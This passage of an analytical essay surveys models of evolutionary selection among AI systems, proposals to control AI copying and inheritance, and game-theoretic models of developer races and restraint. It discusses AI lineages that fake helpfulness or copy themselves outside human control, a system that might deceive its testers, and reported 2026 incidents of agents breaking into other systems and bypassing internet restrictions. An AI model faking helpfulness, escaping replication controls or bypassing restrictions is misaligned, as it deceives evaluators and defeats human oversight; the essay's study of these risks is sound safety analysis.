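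Butler's argument fails in this model if people restart helpful and unhelpful instances alike, because AI systems would then gain nothing by being kind to humans, even if they would die without them. Dependence produces helpful systems only if people use it to favour the helpful ones, and it isn't clear that they would. The owner of a failed system usually decides whether to restart it, and may care more about its revenue than its contribution to public health.

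Payment in normal cycles is a stronger incentive. If $B$ is the reward to an instance as a fraction of its normal earnings, selection favours help from every instance once $rB \ge c$, which has the same form as Hamilton's rule. In the example, with $s = 0.9$, a reward of 12.5% would be enough. Customers already pay for AI services, so the case without rewards may be too pessimistic, but they pay for what is useful to them, which doesn't always benefit people in general.

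The insurance also requires a lineage's instances to act independently. If one instance in five helps, about a fifth of the lineage survives a failure. If all instances make the same choice at the same time, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either constant help or none. In the example, selection then favours constant help only if self-repair is less than about 0.6% as effective as human repair, compared with a limit of about 20% for independent instances. Copies of one model receive different tasks and can behave differently, but they share their training, so real systems probably fall between these limits.

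### How the incentive disappears

A lineage could buy its own protection, for example by paying for backup machines. If each unit of earnings spent this way gives it $\zeta$ units of self-repair, and the same unit spent on helping people brings $rh_H/c$ units of extra human repair, selection favours whichever is larger. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures strike in 5% of cycles, $s$ is 0.95 and the threshold for $\zeta$ is 9. Below 9, the best strategy is to spend about 4.5% of earnings on helping people. Just above 9, it is to spend about the same share entirely on self-repair. The favoured strategy therefore switches abruptly, although the population would take time to follow.

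Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can do only a limited amount of repair work, doubling the number of instances halves each one's share, which makes self-repair twice as important relative to human repair. In the main example with perfect targeting, if self-repair starts at 5% of human repair, selection favours help from about 15% of instances. That figure falls to about 10% after one doubling of AI numbers, below 1% after a second, and zero after a third. This loss of help is permanent if AI numbers can keep growing without human repairs.

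This argument depends on whether hardware or software has failed. Replacing burnt-out chips takes more work when there are more machines, but a single software patch can fix every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao assume here that repairs are limited, but later in the paper they assume that one repair can serve every instance.

People may also stop favouring the helpful systems. Finding out which systems helped and directing repairs to them takes effort, while everybody may enjoy the results. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who make this effort and those who don't, and assume that children inherit the habit. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, the first group grows more slowly because of the effort it makes, and its share of the population shrinks to nothing. If its members keep enough of the benefit for themselves, the habit can survive, but only if enough people have the habit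 early on to make AI systems helpful.

This is the least convincing part of the model as a description of people. Children don't reliably inherit a habit of auditing software, and laws and customs can change many times within a human generation of 25 to 30 years. But free-riding doesn't require inheritance, since a customer who chooses the cheapest provider immediately leaves the checking to others. Governments often deal with such problems by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, but the model doesn't include governments.

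### Whether the help would be enough

Selection might favour some help but too little to keep humans alive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows in each generation at a rate of

$$\gamma_H + \Lambda(\nu)\left[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-\right]$$

Here $\gamma_H$ is the growth rate without AI, $\beta_+$ is the benefit from helpful AI activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm from self-directed activity. $\Lambda(\nu)$ is the overall influence of AI, which rises with $\nu$, the number of instances per human. If that influence has no upper limit, the share of help that humans need in the long run is

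$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

If help does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, half of all AI activity has to be helpful for humans to survive. In the main example, with self-repair at a tenth of human repair, selection favours AI that devotes only about 10% of its activity to helping humans. Humans would then die out if AI could outgrow them without human repairs. For humans to survive at 10%, help would have to do roughly nine times as much good as self-directed activity does harm.

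Human numbers also affect AI behaviour, because helping humans is more valuable when there are more of them to do repairs. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of this feedback, with failures in 10% of cycles, a helping cost of 20% and a required share of 32%. AI systems could partly repair themselves, and the share of help started below 32%. The runs differed only in when failures occurred. In 52% of them, human numbers grew enough within ten human generations for selection to favour more than 32% help. After that, human growth and AI helpfulness reinforced each other.

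Two of these runs show how much the outcome depended on luck. In one, five AI breakdowns during the first human generation held back the AI population, and help passed 32% in the fourth generation. In the other, only one breakdown occurred during the first generation. The AI population grew faster and began to harm people before it had become helpful enough, so human numbers fell, which reduced the incentive to help even further. Breakdowns benefited humans by giving AI more time to become helpful before it began to harm them.

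The outcome is different if AI systems can't repair themselves. As humans become scarce, each failure destroys more of the AI population, so its influence shrinks and the human population doesn't fall to zero. In one simulation, humans declined, the AI population collapsed, humans recovered and the AI population then grew again. This is the closest the model comes to supporting Butler. Complete dependence prevents human extinction even when the AI systems are too unhelpful for steady human growth, but humans still suffer a great deal in the process.

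These survival results all depend on an equation that Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive from food, wages or land. In the equation, all AI activity that doesn't help people harms them. In practice, a system that copied itself using chips and energy nobody else wanted would do little harm, while one that took over farmland could do a lot. The equation also ties human welfare to population growth, but people in rich countries tend to have fewer children, so an AI service that improved people's lives might not increase their numbers.

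No one knows realistic values for the other quantities either. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from illustrative ranges, with no rewards and no self-repair, and selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them. The figure rose to 99.7% when they assumed more frequent failures, less burdensome help, better targeting and a lower required share all at once. With the original ranges, adding a 20% reward in normal cycles raised the figure from 2.4% to 36.4%. They warn against reading any of these figures as the probability of coexistence. The increase is still a reason to think that rewarding helpful systems in ordinary times would be a better plan than waiting for them to break.

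### When human control ends

People can also influence AI systems directly, as in the breeder scenario. Lo and Zhao represent this control as a penalty: an instance that evaluators classify as self-directed loses a fraction of its successors. In their example, evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, and helping reduces growth by 10%. A lineage can also fake helpfulness, which reduces its growth by 15%, or copy itself outside human control, which reduces it by 20%. The table gives each type's growth relative to a self-directed lineage with no penalty.

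| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Only looks helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Real help is the better strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A 10% penalty is too small to make helping worthwhile, and at 90%, evaluators' mistakes harm helpful systems so much that faking works better. Better evaluators would widen this range, but the result holds only if faking is harder than helping. If a system can easily look helpful, as El and Zou's sales models could by inventing product details, no penalty of this kind favours real help.

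Even real help can fade once people lose control over copying, because the penalty was what made it pay. Suppose people then restart failed systems without preference, helping costs 5%, and a human generation contains 50 AI cycles. A lineage that always helps shrinks, relative to a self-directed one, by a factor of about

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

so it keeps only about 8% of its relative size after one human generation. This erosion needs something to select. If control had eliminated every less helpful variant, the population would stay helpful until a new one appeared.

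Helpfulness erodes more slowly if people still favour helpful systems, but the slow decline can be misleading. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. The share of help averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, but eventually settled at 48%, 38% and 20%. The median time to get close to these levels ranged from 12 to 45 human generations. Humans in that example needed a share of one third, so in the 20% case several generations could have lived with systems that seemed safe but were slowly becoming dangerous.

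Control also requires people who can judge AI systems without relying on them. Keeping this ability takes substantial resources if AI does most things better, and it is useful mainly when AI fails. Lo and Zhao therefore find that selection favours less independence among humans as AI becomes more reliable. This is another result about inherited human habits, but a company that dismisses its human experts after years without a serious failure could lose its independence much faster.

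### Becoming one individual

Humans and AI systems would have less to gain from cheating each other if neither could have successors without the other. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing interdependence could lead to a major evolutionary transition in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. In past transitions, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. Natural selection then acts on the larger unit, so the parts come to survive or die out with it.

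Biologists distinguish two kinds of evolutionary transition in which separate individuals join to form a new one. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that the partners are relatives in a fraternal transition, as the cells of a body were, and unrelated in an egalitarian one. The main example of an egalitarian transition is the complex cell, which began when two different microbes merged. A union of humans with self-copying AI would also be egalitarian in this sense, although the partners would not necessarily end up equal.

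The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a scenario imagined by Rainey and Hochberg in which humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners, careers and education, and in people's reliance on it for memory and decisions. But people also rely on electricity without forming a new kind of organism with it. A human–AI pair would be an evolutionary individual only if such pairs, as units, met Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which would require the partners to reproduce together.

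Natural selection can't act on pairs until they reproduce as pairs, so it is hard to explain how they start doing so. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside circumstances can impose the arrangement first. He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one that glows red and one that glows green. Researchers put equal mixtures into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells, used each to start two new ones and discarded the rest. The green strain grew faster, and when the researchers picked wells at random, it had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains survived.

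The slower-growing partner's survival is encouraging for humans, but it depended on someone outside the wells repeatedly choosing the mixture. Rainey expects that the two strains would eventually evolve ways of staying together without this help, but the experiment did not test that.

Rainey imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and copies the algorithms on parents' devices to their children's devices. An AI system would then spread only through the children of the people who used it. Helping its users have and raise children would benefit its own copies but not rival systems in other families. This would remove the weakness that Lo and Zhao identified in simple dependence, where helping humans is a public good that selfish systems can exploit.

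Such an AI would still have reason to improve its users' lives only where this gave them more surviving children. The process would also be very slow. If 1% of families had an AI variant that gave them 10% more surviving children than other families, the variant would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach half of all families. Software changes far faster than that, and people now download new AI systems instead of inheriting them, which breaks the link between a system's success and the family's.

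Rainey thinks today's AI is closer to durable infrastructure, which changes how humans evolve but does not combine with them to form something that reproduces. In a 2026 paper, he suggests companies could go further. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision rules in an AI system, people could copy the system to a new location and recruit staff there. The new company would resemble its parent in heritable ways, and market competition would favour companies that left many descendants. Companies might then select, train and keep workers by how well they followed the AI's routines.

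This version seems more plausible than inheritance within families because it doesn't have to wait for human births. It is also more worrying, because a company can replace its workers. The company would need some humans, at least at first, but not any particular ones, and perhaps fewer in each generation. Every version of Rainey and Hochberg's idea is still speculative. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes their article as an op-ed, and no experiment has yet tested such a transition with humans and AI.

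### What humans would keep

Butler also considered something like a union between humans and machines. In an 1865 essay reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, he rejected his earlier view that machines were creatures with a future of their own, and described them instead as extra limbs that people add to their bodies, beginning with the stick. On this view humans would be in charge, since limbs serve the person they belong to.

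The history of the complex cell suggests that humans might not stay in charge. One of the two original microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will be in charge afterward. Humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they invented AI.

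Nearly all complex cells still contain mitochondria more than a billion years after the merger, and most of these cells can't live without them. But ASU News' *Tracing how cells learned to live without oxygen* (2026) reports on a newly discovered lineage of microbes that is helping scientists understand how mitochondria can shrink or disappear as organisms adapt to places with little oxygen. A merger therefore protects a partner only as long as the merged organism needs what that partner supplies.

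In Rainey and Hochberg's picture, humans supply energy and reproduction. Power stations already provide the energy for AI, so humans would no longer be needed if machines could run the power stations and build their own successors. Butler attached the same condition to his prediction in 1863. Joining humans and AI into one individual doesn't rule this out, though it might make it less likely if selection no longer favoured AI systems that could manage without humans.

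People might also survive but lose much of their freedom. Hochberg says that such a transition would be neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening, because many earlier ones involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, the whole can be stable even if its members fare badly. A body stays healthy while its skin cells die and are replaced, and an individual made of humans and AI could likewise thrive while its human members lost the friendship, play and art that Bostrom feared competition would eliminate. Humans and AI could also share an evolutionary fate without sharing a mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what additional organisation would make a human–AI composite a cognitive individual as well.

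People could insist on keeping the right to leave, and the skills and property they would need to live without AI. But if humans and AI systems can each leave and reproduce alone, they are partners in a mutualism rather than parts of one individual. Selection can still favour AI systems that take the benefits without helping, so people would have to keep checking which systems helped them and rewarding those.

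## Can developers keep selection under human control?

People who want to keep rewarding the AI systems that help them must keep the power to decide which systems get copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree with Boudry about how near the danger of uncontrolled AI evolution is, but they propose ways to prevent it. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, lists interventions that "gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection pressures". These correspond closely to Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Each would slow a developer down, cost it money or make its systems perform worse, so their success depends on whether competing developers would keep them up.

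### Controlling who makes copies

Gating replication means that an AI system can't start new copies of itself without a person's permission. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the proposal would require human approval for deployment and for "self-hosting", in which a system sets itself up to run on machines. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes the required control as centralised, "absolute and complete".

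A company may start thousands of instances of a chatbot in an hour, so a person can't approve each one. People would probably have to approve a version and a maximum number of instances, and prevent agents from launching anything else.

Imperfect control can work if people remove unauthorised copies fast enough, but the case for perfect control is stronger if the copies can vary. Suppose an unauthorised copy makes $m$ further copies, on average, before somebody removes it. If $m$ is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of $1/(1-m)$ copies, counting the first. That is 2 copies if $m$ is 0.5 and 20 if $m$ is 0.95. But if the copies vary, each one is another chance to get a variant with $m$ above 1, which could keep spreading. Gating and fast removal therefore work best on systems that can't change as they copy themselves.

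Smallpox is the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) uses it to show how hard it is to get rid of things that evolve. This difficulty is a reason for developers to put most of their effort into preventing the first unauthorised copy of an AI system.

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can control how the model is copied. It loses that control once it publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded.

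Developers could also let systems evolve in isolation and release them only after testing. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the PNAS paper, describes this as sensible but questions whether it is enough, because a system prone to deception might convince its testers that it was safe. Isolation makes mistakes during breeding less dangerous, but the decision to release still depends on the tests.

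### Controlling what copies inherit

Treating model variants as genetic material means recording each variant's origin and reviewing it before anyone uses it. These variants include adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour), fine-tuned versions and merged models.

Rana and Singh would extend the records to system prompts, stored memories, tool libraries, reward models and deployment settings. They have good reason to, because an AI system can pass on what it has learned, which animals can't do through their genes. They cite Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. A regulator who checked only the underlying model might miss most of what the agent's successors would inherit.

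Such records would help people measure selection, though they wouldn't stop it. In the earlier example of agents that check with a human before acting, retraining hid the selection by offsetting it. People could calculate the two terms of the Price equation separately if they knew which agents descended from which and how many successors each had left. If a dangerous habit appeared in one system, they could also use the records to find which others might have inherited it.

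A more radical idea is to make copying so exact that nothing new ever appears for selection to act on. Computers can do this with little computation. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file. If a copy's checksum differs from the original's, the copy contains an error, and the computer can discard it and try again. With a checksum of 256 binary digits, the chance that a random error goes undetected is about 1 in $10^{77}$.

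Some people conclude that evolution among very capable AI systems would end by itself. A system with goals would have reason to make its successors share them, and the effort of preventing mutations would be small compared with the harm from a population of successors working towards something else. It also would not need mutations to improve, because it could design better successors deliberately. The main objection is that checksums can detect accidental changes to a file, but a system that improves its own reasoning has to change the file deliberately, and its goals may change as well. Supporters reply that the system would have so much to lose from damaging its goals that it would make few such changes, and would make them before it had spread widely.

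Even if they are right, exact copying removes only accidental variation, which was never the main source of differences between AI systems. Two lineages that already differ can copy themselves perfectly while one displaces the other, as in the table of lineages that grow by 10% and 9% a year. Selection stops for lack of variation only when one variant is left. In Harris's model, exact "locked" copies allow selection to push fitness up to its limit. Identical programs can also begin to behave differently as they gather different memories.

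Exact copying is more useful for the modest purpose of ensuring that the system people run is the one that passed the tests. To get the full benefit, a developer would also have to freeze the system's prompts and memories. Customers who want an agent that learns about their business might then prefer a competitor's.

### Controlling what succeeds

People can allow copying and variation and still influence which variants do well. Developers already do this when they choose tests, but customers and investors do it too, and they may all want different things. Müller and colleagues propose routine tests that put deceptive systems at a disadvantage, along with licences, staged releases and audits. A regulator who can refuse a licence also influences which variants succeed.

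Müller and colleagues say in their reply to Boudry that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes breeding riskier. Suppose one version of an agent earns 10% more than another but doesn't always stop when people tell it to. A developer who selects for revenue keeps that version. A fine changes the decision only if the developer expects it to cost more than the extra 10%, whereas a licence that requires reliable shutdown rules the version out however much it earns. Minimum standards therefore suit strong competition better than small penalties do.

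They also work only as well as the test they rely on. Whether an agent stops on command is close to the kind of objective criterion Harris recommends. Honesty is harder to judge, and Lo and Zhao's example shows that severe penalties can favour fakes when evaluators make mistakes.

Rana and Singh want regulators to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks. It would mainly test whether a system can become a lineage, rather than how capable its model is. They name five properties to look for.

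| Property | Examples |
|---|---|
| Copying | The system starts new instances by itself |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next |
| Variation | The system rewrites, merges or retrains parts of itself |
| Selection | Test scores, engagement, sales or survival decide which versions continue |
| Access to the world | Browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's workflows |

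Releases would depend on fixed conditions. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would run in isolated environments and carry a digital signature that people could revoke. Independent logs would record risky actions, and developers would have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance, including some in situations unlike those in training.

The proposal's strength is that a fairly weak model could fail the assessment if the software around it let it copy and change itself, while a very capable model with none of these abilities could pass. Its weakness is that Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but mostly supply prohibitions. Most commercial AI already shows some inheritance, variation and selection, so the assessment would have to specify how much of each is too much. Their letter doesn't set those limits, and it contains no data.

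### Racing to the precipice

A developer that follows all these rules may finish behind one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

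A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1-e$ if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after any disaster. The number $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when

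$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams and more enmity both lower $s$. A larger $\mu$ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Here is the chance of disaster that follows from the model's formulas when $\mu$ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

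| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge about capabilities increases the danger here because it lets teams judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to skip precautions. If every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. The last two figures for five teams differ by less than a percentage point.

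Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety. Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity between teams and the importance of skill are both low.

"Racing to the Precipice" suggests merging teams and reducing enmity between them. In its example with five teams and no information, halving enmity ($e$) cuts the risk of an AI disaster from 60% to 20%. A joint project or a share in the winner's profits might reduce enmity.

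The model is less informative about promises, because each team chooses only once and cannot watch the others and respond. The percentages depend on numbers that nobody has measured, so the directions of the effects deserve more attention than their sizes.

### When regulation helps and when it costs too much

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) treats safety as a trait under selection. In its model, developers imitate more successful developers, so carelessness can spread through an industry even if nobody calculates that it is the best choice.

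A race has several steps, and developers earn some income at each step, with a large prize at the end. Careful developers pay for precautions. Careless ones work $s$ times as fast, but they face a risk $p_r$ of a setback that wipes out their gains, and monitors may also catch them. A third kind starts out careful, then copies its opponent's previous move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. For example, a prize of 10,000 over 100 steps is worth 100 per step, compared with an income of 4. Two careful developers share the prize, but a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize unless the careless one suffers a setback.

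The table shows roughly what each developer can expect to gain per unit of time if careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. A value of 1 represents the whole prize won at careful speed.

| Risk of a setback | Both careful | Both careless | Which behaviour spreads | Effect of requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | Carelessness | Developers lose |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | Carelessness | Developers gain |
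| 90% | 0.50 | 0.075 | Care | Hardly any |

When $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/s$ (about 33% here), developers do better if all of them are careful. But selection favours care only when $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/(3s)$ (about 78%). The factor of 3 arises because a careless developer may take the whole prize from a careful one. Regulation helps between these limits, where carelessness spreads even though everyone would prefer care. Above 78%, developers become careful without regulation. Below 33%, regulation slows down work that would have been worthwhile on average despite the setbacks.

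With more than two developers in a short race, regulation helps under a wider range of conditions, and there are no longer any conditions under which developers become careful by themselves. A larger field is more likely to include at least one careless developer, who then wins. Extra teams also usually increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Han and colleagues find that in long races, selection can instead favour too much caution, and that less monitoring would make developers better off when the risk is low. If the prize is a million steps away, it is worth only 0.01 per step, so developers mostly care about their current income and about not getting caught. A regulator therefore has to know whether the prize is near, which is one of the main things AI researchers disagree about.

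These calculations count only what developers gain and lose. The short-race results also held when Han and colleagues had developers share the effects of a disaster, but those versions still leave out harm to everyone else. At a 20% risk, the advantage of being careless is only 0.10, so counting a fairly modest harm to bystanders would reverse the result. Accepting a risk of up to one in three may be reasonable when a failure would ruin a company, but not when it could kill people who never joined the race.

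### Racing and pacing as self-fulfilling expectations

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a developer's own interest, because people overestimate the benefits of winning and because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The paper disputes the description of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, which makes restraint look hopeless because racing is the best reply to anything a rival does.

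*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a company is sure that its rival will go ahead anyway, it faces the catastrophe whether it races or not, so the size of the loss does not affect its decision. Restraint becomes rational if slowing down changes either what the rival does or how likely the disaster is.

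*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible.

Compare two companies that start level with safety research and either race forever or keep pace with it. Let $k$ be the rate at which their profits grow when both race, and assume that racing brings a constant risk of disaster $\lambda$ per year. Pacing is then worth more to both if

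$$\lambda > (1-g)k$$

If profits grow by 10% a year when developers race, and safety research moves half as fast as they do, slowing development to match it would reduce profit growth to 5% a year. Giving up the other 5% is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year.

That makes pacing better for the two companies together, but one of them might still gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of these two outcomes, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate risks, both are stable because each company does what it expects the other to do. A credible announcement could then change the outcome without changing either company's interests.

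Companies must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. A company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increases danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to a rival's move. Companies that release new models every few months can respond to each other, so openness probably helps them more than it hurts. If one secret step could decide the race, their finding would be more relevant.

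Fudenberg and Koh's model may be too optimistic because it includes only two companies and assumes that safety research advances at a steady speed whatever those companies do. It also assumes that companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, which may be too pessimistic, since any concern for the public would make pacing easier.

### Restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is fairly direct evidence that competition can undo a promise a company makes alone. It doesn't show that a joint promise would fail, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors and may hardly reduce the overall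 risk.

OpenAI, however, did stop some of its work. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, after an agent in training bypassed internet restrictions, it said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Reuters then reported that it had also dropped a release planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

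These decisions are better evidence than promises, since a company can lose customers by delaying. A leading developer can evidently pause for a while despite competition. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had visibly failed, and it decided for itself when to resume. A company also has selfish reasons to fix a product that breaks into other companies' systems. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would slow down before a failure, or stay stopped for a year while a rival caught up.

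In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh, who wrote their paper partly in response, note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* reported that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had pledged to do the same.

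In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the pledge about evaluators matters more than the endorsements. Evaluators inside a company could shorten the time it can hide its progress, provided they are allowed to tell outsiders what they find. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, and a leader who intended to race might do it too. The support also wasn't universal. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, although he cited his own company's delay. One large company that keeps racing could draw the others back in.

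More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asks Washington to back work between countries on building the tools that pacing would require. So there is wide support among people who understand the technology, but the request suggests they don't think the tools exist yet. The signatures also don't show what the signatories' employers would do. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. That objection has some force, because the licences and audits that would restrain selection cost a small newcomer proportionally more than a large company.

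On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord shows that fierce competitors will agree to the same terms when those terms require oversight but not a slower pace. Because it is voluntary, a company could still ignore its auditor if the findings would delay a product and a rival was about to release a competing one.

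## Would ending the competition take a single world authority?

A stricter agreement than the White House accord would need someone who could make every competitor comply. Bostrom argues that if unchecked competition would produce the mindless or joyless agents he describes, only a singleton could prevent that outcome.

### Why local restraint fails

Bostrom thinks trying to stop such agents from ever appearing could only supplement other measures. Learning and new abilities can change what an agent wants, so preventing them completely would require banning experiments and social change. It would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He does think narrow bans could be useful, such as a ban on building powerful AI systems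 with goals hostile to human values.

The alternative is to change which agents succeed. Suppose a country has two equally large groups of businesses. One is run by joyless agents and grows by 10% a year, while the other is run by agents who keep time for art and friendship and grows by 8%. A tax that moves one percentage point of growth from the first group to the second brings both to 9%, so neither displaces the other. Bostrom prefers such a tax to a ban because joyless agents could still do the work at which they are most productive.

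If a neighbouring country has only joyless businesses and no such tax, its wealth grows by 10% a year. The taxed country's share of their combined wealth then shrinks towards zero, like that of the slower lineage in the earlier table. Selection has returned, but now it acts between countries instead of between businesses. The taxed country can still grow richer, so the danger is again greatest if land and energy are scarce or the neighbour can take them by force.

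Bostrom doubts that people in a free market could protect the agents they value just by spending their own money on them, without any tax. More productive agents might become strong enough to rob the others, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. The values of the people who pay could also change over time. And if a million people all want such lives to exist in the distant future, each spends the money on something else because one contribution makes almost no difference.

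### What a singleton would control

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because they could compete with it.

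A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code with a rule that its followers favour each other. Once enough people followed such a code and could detect who broke it, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. A machine might enforce a few background rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise be almost undetectable.

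The singleton also wouldn't have to give the agents that people value an advantage in every part of the economy. Robots that own property and feel nothing could do useful work and increase the total resources available. The singleton would need to act only against agents that threatened to reduce what the valued agents have.

Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that his claim that only a singleton can control evolution is partly true by definition. He would count even a group of independent states as a singleton if they had an agreement that nobody could break. The substantive part of his claim is that the control must cover everyone who could compete.

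### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi says any of three conditions could, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent actors, or a strong advantage for defence. A defensive advantage is an alternative to a single world authority because a group that nobody can successfully attack may be able to ignore its competitors.

A world government could ban unwanted practices that bring a competitive advantage. National elites might create one voluntarily by handing power to international bodies, which currently rely on weak incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it believes are building weapons. A new ideology might also unite the world, perhaps unexpectedly. Someone trying to predict in the year 600 who would come to rule the Middle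 East would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would have missed Islam.

The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That figure seems a little high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. That might still be enough for conquest, but several countries could accelerate at about the same time. Influence also depends on weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the influence.

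Assadi finds evidence both for and against a single world authority emerging. Political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world.

Rivals can sometimes coordinate without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi weakly expects people to get better at bargaining, but thinks extreme confidence about the long run would be a mistake.

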